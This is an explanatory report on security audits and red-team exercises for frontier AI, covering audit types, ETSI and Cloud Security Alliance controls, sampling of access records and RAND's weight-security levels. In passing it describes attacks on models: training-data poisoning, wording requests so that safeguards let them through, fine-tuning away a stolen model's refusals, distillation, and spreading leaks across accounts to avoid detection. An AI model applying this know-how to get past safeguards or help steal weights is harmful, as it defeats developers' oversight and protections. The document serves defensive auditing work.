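# Security audits and red-team exercises for frontier AI systems

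## What a security audit of an AI system is

A security audit of an AI system is an independent examination of how well the system, and the company that built it, withstand theft, tampering and misuse. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with criteria set in advance, and reports a conclusion that customers, insurers, regulators and the company's own board can rely on. Banks and software firms have long undergone such audits, but the practice is new for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that outside assessments in January 2026 still dealt mostly with what models can do, and much less with the security and management of the companies that train them.

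Much of the subject concerns the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer (the company that trains the model) adds safeguards such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. These restrain people who use the model through the company's product but do very little to restrain someone who has stolen the weights, which is why the research organisation RAND has a separate scale of five security levels for weight theft.

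### What an attacker could take, change or misuse

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A security audit needs a slightly different division, because weights sit in storage for a long time and a company's staff use a model before the public does. The table gives one attack for each stage, though most stages are open to several.

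| Stage | Kind of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Alter | Slip malicious samples into the training data to influence how the finished model behaves |
| Training | Alter | Compromise an outside software library on which the training code depends |
| Storage of weights | Steal | Copy the weights |
| Internal use | Misuse | Use an employee's account to reach a version of the model with few safeguards |
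| Public release | Misuse | Word a harmful request so that the safeguards let it through |
| Updates | Alter | Send out a tampered model file through the update mechanism |
| Retirement | Steal | Recover training data or users' records from old backups |

Any security engineer would recognize some of these attacks, but probably not data poisoning. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary software flaw usually comes from one isolated mistake, such as a badly configured permission, while a model's failure may stem from particular data whose effect appears only much later. An auditor who tests the finished model at release may therefore miss the problem, and needs records of where the data came from and who could change it.

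Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage. A developer keeps many versions of a model at once, such as training snapshots, research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an audit covers the best-behaved versions and readers assume its findings apply to the rest.

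### The model, its safeguards and the company

Testers of AI systems test three different things, and reports on one are often mistaken for reports on another. Tests of the model's behaviour measure what it can do and what it tends to do. To measure the worst it can do, testers want the safeguards switched off, since a filter that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could have given it. Tests of the safeguards check whether a determined user can still get harmful help from the product. Tests of the company target its networks, buildings and staff, and may include attempts to steal the model.

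A hypothetical case shows how much the results can differ. A developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Outside assessors give it several hundred office tasks with passwords and private files within reach, and report that it opens only those each task requires. Another team attacks the filters that block requests for help with computer break-ins and gets almost nothing through. Nobody tests the contractor who maintains the backup servers. An attacker phones him, pretends to be the help desk, gets his password and copies the model's weights. The attacker then runs the model without filters and removes its good conduct with a little further training. Both teams' findings are still accurate, but they apply to the developer's product, which the attacker no longer needs to use.

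Brundage and colleagues call this pattern a "boundary mismatch," where a developer defends its public interface well but its training systems and storage poorly. They class it as one of a wider group of abstraction errors, in which an examiner draws a conclusion about the whole from a sound finding about a part. They note that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that controls on the model do not protect its weights from theft.

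Gomez and colleagues use a different division, which matters when comparing reports. They put refusals and filters at the "model level"; protection of the weights, logging and incident response at the "system level"; and board oversight and the power to stop a release at a separate "governance level".

The research literature is also split between work on attacking models and work on attacking companies. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning the target's systems or doing the preparatory work that begins a conventional engagement, such as agreeing terms with the target. Sinha and colleagues argue that the two fields should merge because real attackers take the weakest route, whether or not it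 runs through a model.

Some people argue for keeping AI security separate from cybersecurity. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and fear that the habits of cybersecurity will impose the wrong structure on a fast-moving field. The argument seems unpersuasive for theft of weights, since the thief in the example didn't need to know anything about AI until after the theft. It is stronger for safeguards. A security team can usually fix a software bug with a small change to the code and test again, but many flaws in models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues themselves stress. Researchers have studied images doctored to fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress against them. A developer can therefore use a list of findings to decide where to add layers of defence, but will learn much less from it about how to fix the flaws.

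### Five kinds of examination

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Its result applies to the version tested, under the conditions of the test. The score can be judged good or bad only once somebody has decided what level is acceptable.

*Conformity assessment: Vocabulary and general principles* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far "specified requirements" are met. The requirements must be settled before the audit starts, and the conclusion applies to the systems, period and risks in the audit's scope. Its evidence may include an evaluation. Because a company can easily pass an audit against a policy that requires little, Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a developer's claims and to measure its practice against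 outside standards. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *penetration testing*, describes assessors who, usually under specific constraints, "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system". The test shows whether these particular experts can get past the defences in the time they have. If they get in easily, a real attacker of similar ability probably could too. A failed break-in is some evidence that the defences are strong, but it is weaker evidence than most readers of a clean report suppose, because a better-funded attacker might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues single out state-backed attackers as the hardest and most expensive to imitate.

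A red-team exercise tests an organisation, not just a single system. The name comes from war games. Majumdar and colleagues recount that red pieces stood for the enemy in the Prussian army's 1812 version. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack, under real-world conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes. The attackers may target staff as well as machines, and NIST's control catalogue SP 800-53 lists email, telephone calls and looking over people's shoulders among the methods. Written rules of engagement set out what the team may do, to which targets, and when it must stop. The exercise shows whether an attacker could reach a particular goal by some route. It also shows whether the defenders noticed and how they responded, which a test of a single system may never reveal.

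*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the settled meaning of "red-teaming" in cybersecurity with a "fuzzier" one in AI. In AI, the term may mean only typing hostile requests into a chatbot, which tests behaviour or safeguards. It can also mean something broader. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own operations, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on complete systems, which goes beyond scoring the safety of the model alone. Readers therefore have to check what a red team attacked.

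Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. ISO warns that this statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. ISO does not issue certificates for its own standards and, on its web page *Conformity assessment*, refers companies to outside certification bodies. Buyers can use a certificate to confirm that a product was independently found to meet a standard, but they can conclude nothing beyond the scope written on it. Frontier developers already hold certificates against ISO standards and reports under SOC 2, a scheme for auditing the controls of service companies. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance also covered company-wide governance or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

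### Who examines, and with what access

ISO classifies examinations by the examiner's relation to the product. In a first-party examination, the developer examines itself. A second-party examiner has a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital group that inspects a model before buying it. ISO also includes regulators who act for consumers in this category. A third-party examiner is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the product.

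A review by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control. The internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI developers would also be first-party, even if outsourced, as long as the company controlled the work. ISO defines independence in terms of control and authority, and covers conflicts of interest under a separate term, impartiality. An assessor may therefore be formally free of the developer's control but still need its permission for the next test. Brundage and colleagues describe today's evaluators as dependent on company goodwill.

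What an examiner can find also depends on how far into the model the developer lets them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for instance the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of the activity inside its network.
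- White-box access opens the full internals and lets testers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further themselves.

Testers with only black-box access can show that a model has a dangerous ability by drawing it out, but they have weak grounds for saying the ability is absent, because they may not have thought of the right request. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access permits stronger attacks and closer study of how the model works. They also argue that "outside-the-box" access, to things such as code, training data, documents and internal test results, helps auditors target their own tests. Brundage and colleagues report that in practice outsiders mostly get black-box access at the developer's discretion.

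Sources define these access labels differently. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues allow black-box access to include that text, whereas Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. They also differ on fine-tuning, which is a white-box method for Charnock and colleagues and an outside-the-box one for Brundage and colleagues. Penetration testers use the same terms in another sense. *Penetration Testing*, from the engineers' association IEEE, uses "white-box" to mean that the tester starts with source code, system documents and network diagrams. A white-box test of a company's network may therefore involve no access to a model.

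Time and information matter as well as access, and Charnock and colleagues treat them separately. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, both outside bodies, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with four days can make only limited use of full access to a model's internals. Each grant of access also creates a new way for secrets to leak. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and a dishonest tester could misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues respond that developers can let testers run deeper analyses through a controlled interface without handing over the weights, give them accounts that expire, and log what they do.

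### Whether a control exists, and whether it worked

An auditor can check three things about a security measure, or control, such as a developer's rule that two people must approve every transfer of weights out of storage. The first is whether the rule exists, which a policy document or a software setting will show. The second is whether it would prevent theft if everyone followed it. It might not if one engineer can hold two accounts, or if the rule leaves out the backups. The third is whether people followed it on every transfer over a set period, such as January to June.

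Financial auditors have long distinguished between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Under *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, a control is well designed if it would meet its objective when competent people with the proper authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs as designed and the person running it has the necessary competence and authority.

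The standard also ranks types of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own to show that a control is effective. To test the two-person rule, an auditor would check that each transfer in the log was approved by two different people, then attempt a transfer with only one approval to see whether the system refuses it. Tests over a longer period provide stronger evidence than tests over a shorter one. The PCAOB accepts that a control may fail occasionally and still be effective, which is reasonable for invoices but much harder to accept for model weights, because one unapproved transfer can expose all of them.

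SOC 2 reports come in two types. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit*, type 1 covers the description of the system and the design of its controls, and type 2 also covers whether the controls operated effectively. If a developer advertises "a SOC 2 report" without giving the type, readers can't tell whether the audit assessed how well the controls worked in practice.

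Evidence gathered over a period is more useful for auditing an AI company's organizational controls than its models, because the models change faster. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a twelve-month test would span about three of them. Between releases, a new tool or a relaxed filter can also change how the same weights behave in use, and Brundage and colleagues think a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Logging and access rules change more slowly, and lines of authority more slowly still. A refusal rate measured in January may describe a model that the company no longer sells by December, but an auditor can still reasonably say then that the two-person rule held all year.

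## Auditing each stage of a model's life: the ETSI standard and the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines

An audit needs written criteria before it can begin. For the security of AI systems, auditors can now choose between two published documents, a short European standard from ETSI and a much longer list of controls from the US-based Cloud Security Alliance, which comes with step-by-step instructions for auditors. The ETSI standard is easier to read, but it contains almost nothing on how to test a requirement, so an auditor would probably want both.

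### ETSI's baseline requirements

The standard began as a voluntary British code of practice. Between May and August 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on its plans, and 80% of respondents supported them, according to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The National Cyber Security Centre's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, report that respondents mainly wanted more guidance on how to follow the code, and that the updated code added a principle on disposing of AI systems.

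DSIT then took the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published a specification based on it, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and turned that into a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The current text is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The British government planned to revise its code to match, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

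The standard has 13 principles spread over five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The April version has 72 separately trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Most apply to particular roles, mainly "Developers", who create or adapt a model, and "System Operators", who run it. A frontier company that trains a model and runs it in its own products has to meet the requirements for both roles.

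Auditors need to distinguish "shall", which marks a requirement in ETSI's drafting rules, from "should", which marks a recommendation. The standard requires developers to have every released model tested as part of a security assessment, but only recommends that they use independent testers. It requires System Operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. A company could therefore leave its logs unread without breaking a requirement. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to check a system against these provisions.

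### The AI Controls Matrix and its audit guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit organisation, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. The current version, described in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the original, and comes with a 320-question questionnaire. The Matrix includes all of the Alliance's older list for cloud computing, so most of it covers ordinary matters such as encryption keys, departing staff and access to buildings. A new domain on model security has 13 controls. A company can publish its answers to the questionnaire in the Alliance's public registry (Level 1 of a scheme called STAR for AI) or go on to an outside audit (Level 2).

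The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate audit instructions for different kinds of company. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that train models. For the more detailed controls, the auditor interviews the staff responsible, obtains all the records, checks that none are missing, and inspects a sample.

The Alliance is also writing an annex on catastrophic risks, including loss of human oversight, with support from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, according to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a timetable for the annex, with pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and public registry entries in the second.

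### Six controls, from data to disposal

The table draws on both documents and lists one control for each stage, using the Alliance's codes. The Alliance leaves much to the auditor's professional judgment, so the tests are examples of what its steps would involve in practice, and the last column is an interpretation of what the requirements rule out.

| Stage | Requirement | Evidence | Test | Failure |
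|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance (DSP-20) | Document and trace the sources of training data | Source records, collection dates, logs of changes to datasets | Pick items from a finished dataset and trace each to its source | The developer can't say where an item came from or which models it went into |
| Integrity of training code (AIS-12) | Keep code under version control, with review and automated scanning | Change history, review records, scan reports | Match a sample of changes to reviews, then try to add a change without one | Unreviewed code reached a training run |
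| Access to weights (IAM-06) | Authorise and record every grant of access | Access lists, approvals, login records | Compare the lists with the systems' own logs, then sample the grants | Someone had access without approval |
| Release approval (CCC-02) | Test each model against release standards before it goes out | Test results, dated approvals, deployment logs | Match deployed versions to approvals with earlier dates | A model went out before the security team approved it |
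| Monitoring and response (LOG-03, SEF-04) | Alert the responsible staff to security events and rehearse the response | Alert settings, incident records, exercise reports | Plant a harmless anomaly and time the reaction | No alert, or an alert that nobody picks up |
| Disposal (DSP-16, CEK-14) | Delete data on schedule and destroy keys that are no longer needed | Retention schedule, deletion logs, key records | Pick a retired model and look for surviving copies | A readable copy or a working key remains |

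Data records matter because a developer will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, as ETSI acknowledges. Suppose a developer learns in October that somebody planted malicious text on a public forum in March. If it recorded the web address and collection time of every page, it can check whether it copied that page while the text was there, and then which models trained on the copy. ETSI recommends recording both details but doesn't require it. A developer whose records said only "public forums, collected in spring" might meet the mandatory requirements and still be unable to check whether it had copied the malicious text. Even good records don't show that the data is clean, but they let the developer investigate if a problem is found.

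For training code, the auditor looks for protected branches, which are settings that stop anyone from changing the main copy of the code directly. Review records are weaker evidence than they seem, because a colleague who approves two thousand lines in one minute leaves the same record as one who spent a day on them. The Alliance's separate control on training pipelines (MDS-01) therefore sensibly has auditors review the code in depth themselves.

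Developers can compute a cryptographic hash of a finished model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one of the weights. Under control MDS-08, they should recompute and compare hashes at least once a year and whenever the file changes hands. The hashes are some of the best evidence in the audit because an auditor can repeat the calculation. However, they can't reveal tampering that happened before the developer computed the first hash. An attacker who can edit both the file and the stored hashes can also hide a change, so the Alliance has the auditor check who can access the hashes.

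ETSI's standard gives little detail on access to weights. The only provision that names weights requires "proportionate protections" where they could be confidential, but it doesn't specify what kind of attacker the protections should stop, as RAND's security levels do. The Alliance's guidelines are more specific, recommending that privileged access expire and that no individual have access to both the raw training data and the production models. The auditor's list of who or what can change a model has to include automated systems as well as people, since a training pipeline that can overwrite weights is as useful to an intruder as an engineer's password.

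ETSI requires testing when a developer releases a model to operators or "End-users", and it defines end-users to include employees who use a model for their work. On that reading, a developer has to test an internal coding assistant before its own engineers start using it, although many people would take "release" to mean public release. For release approval, the Alliance has auditors include emergency releases in the sample, which makes sense because people skip steps when they are in a hurry.

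The monitoring test in the table is based on another of the Alliance's controls, CCC-07. The auditor creates artificial faults, such as a model file that doesn't match its records, and checks whether the right team gets an alert in time. This is much better evidence than a screenshot of the alert settings, but it shows only that one alarm works when somebody sets it off, which a careful thief would try to avoid. The written response plan also needs a trial, and the Alliance wants exercises to include risks particular to models, such as poisoned data.

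Disposal is the hardest stage to verify because the auditor has to establish that something no longer exists. If a developer encrypted every copy of the weights, destroying the key makes even a forgotten backup useless, provided nobody kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy. ETSI's provision on decommissioning requires secure deletion of "applicable data and configuration details" but doesn't mention the weights by name. Some developers may want to keep old models for research, in which case an auditor should treat those weights as still in storage and check access to them like any others.

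### What a sample of access records supports

Auditors often test a sample of records because they can't read them all, and it is easy to conclude too much from a sample. Suppose a developer has a rule that nobody gets access to stored weights until a second person has approved it, and that every grant has an end date. An auditor wants to know whether staff followed the rule from January to June. She decides in advance to accept a failure rate of at most 5%.

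The developer's approval system lists 1,200 grants. The auditor first checks whether the list is complete by comparing it with the storage system's own records, much as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, and finds 12 grants missing from the list. An administrator had made them by hand during an outage, without approval, so no sample from the approval system would have included them.

She then picks 60 of the 1,200 at random and finds two exceptions. In one, a manager approved the access three hours after it began. In the other, a contractor could still open the storage five weeks after his end date.

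The control fails her test. Two exceptions out of 60 is 3.3%, which is below 5%, but the sample is small and she may have been lucky. If a share *p* of all grants broke the rule, the chance that 60 random grants would all be clean is about (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so a completely clean sample would have let her say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 5%. With two exceptions, she has to add up the chances of finding none, one or two, and the total doesn't fall to 5% until *p* reaches about 10%. She can therefore say with the same confidence only that fewer than about 120 of the 1,200 grants broke the rule.

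She could draw more records. Two exceptions in about 125 would bring the upper limit down to 5%, so the next 65 would all have to be free of exceptions. The audit plan should specify in advance when to extend the sample, since an auditor who extends it only when the first result is bad will pass too many controls.

She can report that the developer had an approval process but that staff didn't follow it consistently enough over the six months to meet the limit. To determine whether anyone took the weights, she would still have to find out what the contractor's account was used for in those five weeks and what happened under the 12 grants made by hand.

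A limit of 5% is also questionable for model weights, where a single bad grant can be enough to let someone steal them. If only one of the 1,200 grants went to a thief, a random sample of 60 would miss it 95% of the time. Approvals and logins are both computer records, so the auditor can compare all 1,200 with a script and save the sample for questions that need human judgment, such as whether the stated reason for access made sense.

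### What existing certificates cover

When asked for an audit, a developer may send the certificates it already has. A SOC 2 report always addresses security, and the company chooses whether to add subjects such as confidentiality or availability. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has a system for assessing its information security risks, choosing controls to deal with them and reviewing the results. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI, with requirements on matters such as responsibilities and risk assessment.

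AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, is designed to leave general security to older schemes such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which is one reason some firms now offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. According to Bregkou, 97 of the Matrix's 247 controls fall outside AIUC-1 for this reason, in areas such as physical security, staff and business continuity. Many of these controls help to protect model weights, and model testing can't make up for poor staff vetting or unsecured server rooms.

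However, a developer could hold a valid ISO 27001 certificate that covers its customer-facing platform but not the cluster that trains its models or the storage beside it. The Alliance directs auditors to obtain a developer's reports and confirm that they cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the version for companies that build products on other firms' models, adds a check on whether the reports address risks specific to AI.

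ISO 42001 looks closer to what is needed because it covers much of the same subject matter as the Matrix. Bregkou's figures measure this overlap. Of the Matrix's 247 controls, the Alliance found no gap with ISO 42001 for 145, a partial gap for 97 and a full gap for only five. But Bregkou describes ISO 42001 as a set of requirements and high-level objectives, and the Matrix as a way to put them into practice. An ISO 42001 auditor may well have confirmed that a developer has a process for controlling access without comparing 1,200 approvals with the storage logs.

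None of the three schemes requires the auditor to try to steal the weights or get past the safeguards, though the evidence may include a penetration test.

### The objection that control lists become box-ticking

Critics of control lists complain that companies learn to satisfy the list instead of improving their security. The Alliance's text is open to this complaint. Many controls begin with "Establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain", and a company can satisfy the first four verbs by writing a document, having it signed and emailing it. In many of the audit steps, the auditor just confirms that the document exists and that somebody reviewed it within the year.

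Worse, some of the steps don't match their controls. Control IAM-18 is about restricting AI agents to the tools they need, but the four steps listed under it for model providers cover users' consent to training on their data and the removal of their records. An auditor could complete all four without checking which tools an agent can reach. In the same document, the steps for secure model formats (MDS-13) apply to a different kind of company. These look like editing mistakes, which the Alliance can correct. Auditors would notice them at once if they were thinking about the risk, but not if they were ticking boxes.

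The best reply is that lists help auditors catch what people forget. In the previous section's example, a list with entries for contractors and backups would have led an auditor to the man whose password the thief used. The lists also include tests, such as the planted faults and the attempts to make changes without permission. An auditor who runs these tests learns much more than one who only collects policies.

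Another reply is that auditors can collect evidence continuously instead of once a year, and a separate specification, TS 104 008, describes how to do this for AI systems. ETSI presents it as a way to turn high-level legal requirements into criteria that a company can monitor continuously. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, contrasts its ongoing evidence and automated checks with one-off audits. For the access rule, a script could check every new grant against its approval each night, which would reveal the contractor's expired access the next morning instead of after five weeks.

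Continuous checking largely solves the problem of audits going out of date, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen check. A script built from the steps under IAM-18 would run every night without error and never examine an agent's tools. The objection therefore applies most to audits that only review documents, and to readers who treat a completed checklist as proof that an attacker would fail. A checklist covers only the attack routes its writers thought of, and finding the others takes a red team.

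## Grading protection against theft of a model: RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a widely used scale for grading security by the kind of attacker it would stop, which a list of controls alone doesn't show. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defines five classes of attacker with a security level to match each. The scale covers theft of the weights, including attempts to imitate a model by querying it, but not poisoned training data or misuse of the product.

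RAND concentrated on the weights because a thief can use them almost at once. It cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million, while a thief could generate about 750 words with a stolen model for less than half a cent. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but RAND thinks that is easier to steal than the weights because an engineer can memorize it.

### The attackers and the levels

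| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
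| SL4 | Standard state operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The definitions of the higher levels give weaker assurance that a system will stop the attackers it is meant to stop. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, who are criminals, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

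RAND gives a benchmark for each level, a set of measures that the experts thought were roughly the minimum. SL1 requires encryption, multifactor login and a log of who opened the weights. At SL2, the developer keeps every copy of the weights on servers, not laptops, and hires an outside firm for a penetration test. SL3 restricts staff to software that makes copying the weights difficult, and requires two independent layers of defence, so that each should still work if the other fails. SL4 requires four such layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers.

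RAND doesn't offer these benchmarks as a complete standard and accepts that a company may reach the same protection by other means. An auditor therefore has to judge whether a substitute protects the model as well as the measure it replaces.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine groups. Anyone who defends an office network would recognise four of the groups: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the model. The other five are attacks on AI software or through the model's interface; eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of staff.

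Almost all of these routes have been used somewhere. RAND included a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or, in a few instances, if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a developer could reach SL3 without defending against them.

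The scores are less certain for some attack routes than for others. Experts largely agreed on the scores for ordinary hacking but disagreed on those for spies, break-ins and suppliers. For attacks specific to AI, they mostly agreed that nobody knew what the scores should be.

Each score also describes a single operation, and RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the odds of theft. If a defence stops 90% of operations and each attempt is independent, a thief is more likely than not to succeed within seven attempts. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, though they would spread these over many targets.

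One AI-specific route is distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the answers of the model it wants to copy. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that China-based AI companies were doing this to US models. An auditor who examined only the storage servers would miss distillation, because the attacker needs only customer accounts.

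### How an auditor would reach a grade

The auditor and the developer first settle which class of attacker the defences should stop. RAND leaves that choice to others, since it depends on how dangerous the model would be if stolen. The auditor then lists every setting in which the weights exist. RAND considers five: training, research, the company's internal use, the public product, and copies that run on a customer's premises. For each setting, the auditor goes through the 38 attack routes, strikes out those that can't apply, and tests the defences against the rest.

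A system's grade depends on its least protected path to the weights because, as RAND observes, different kinds of attack are often "independent paths" to them. Money spent blocking one path doesn't make up for a gap in another. Extra barriers along a single path do help, because the thief has to get past each in turn.

Take an invented developer that wants to show it has reached SL3. Its model fills 2 terabytes. It encrypts every stored copy with a strong cipher, keeps the keys in dedicated hardware, and is proud of both. The auditor hires an outside team, which gets these results:

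| Route | What the team tried | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen storage | Removed a backup drive and tried to read it | SL3 |
| Physical entry | Tried to reach the servers without authorisation | SL3 |
| Supplier | Used a maintenance firm's account to look for a way in | SL3 |
| Public product | Sent the kind of bulk queries that distillation requires | SL3 |
| Staff access | Logged in as an ordinary researcher and copied out a dummy weights file | SL2 |

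The last test succeeded because 420 researchers have permission to open the weight files directly, and the system decrypts the files for anyone with permission. Their debugging software needs direct access, as RAND notes many popular tools do. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them.

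The developer therefore gets SL2. RAND's benchmark for that level allows the whole relevant development team access and doesn't count insiders among the attackers. The researchers also log in with hardware security keys, as SL2 requires, so an opportunist couldn't log in with just a stolen password.

A criminal group might do better. Suppose it has a 1% chance of compromising any given researcher, through a bribe, a threat or a hijacked computer, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it compromises at least one of the 420 is 1 − 0.99^420, or about 98.5%. With 50 researchers, it would still be about 40%.

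Cutting the numbers is only part of the repair. RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out, with a quota of, for example, 1 gigabyte a month each. It also advises developers to assume that the weights take up at most a tenth of the file's size, because a thief could make do with rounded weights or part of the model. On that assumption, a thief would need 200 gigabytes of this model. One compromised account would take more than 16 years to leak that much, but 50 accounts together would take four months. Before raising the grade, the auditor should check whether anybody would notice 50 researchers using their full quota every month.

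### Where the developers stand

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a public security standard for the company's more capable models, introduced in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 alongside measures against misuse. This standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but Anthropic prescribes safeguards based on what a model can do, while RAND bases its levels on the attacker. A company that reports "level 3" on its own scale has therefore not necessarily been graded on RAND's.

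Anthropic previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, but it changed its commitments in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if its competitors match them. The argument has some merit, since a developer that slowed down alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change leaves outsiders with fewer commitments to hold the company to.

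On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3.

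RAND's definition of SL3 includes protection against insiders, although press accounts describe the level as protection against criminals. Even a company just short of SL3 may therefore be exposed to theft by its own employees, as the invented developer was, even if no foreign government targets it.

The grades were also passed on by two unnamed people rather than published in an audit, so readers can't tell which copies of the weights the reviewers looked at, which attack routes they tested, or whether they tried to steal anything. The reported grades are still plausible, and older evidence is consistent with them. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, which works on the highest level, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. Under RAND's benchmarks, a company that did so would fall short of SL2.

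### Showing that a state would fail

A developer cannot easily prove that its security would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that finds no trace of a break-in may have repelled an attack or failed to detect it. The experts also disagreed about what would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out anybody, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

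This is a good reason to distrust any certificate for SL4 or SL5, but failing grades remain largely trustworthy. The invented developer fell short of SL3 because an ordinary login was enough to copy the file, which an assessor can see without knowing a spy agency's secret methods. RAND similarly presents the benchmarks as a way to notice that a company consistently falls short of what experts expect.

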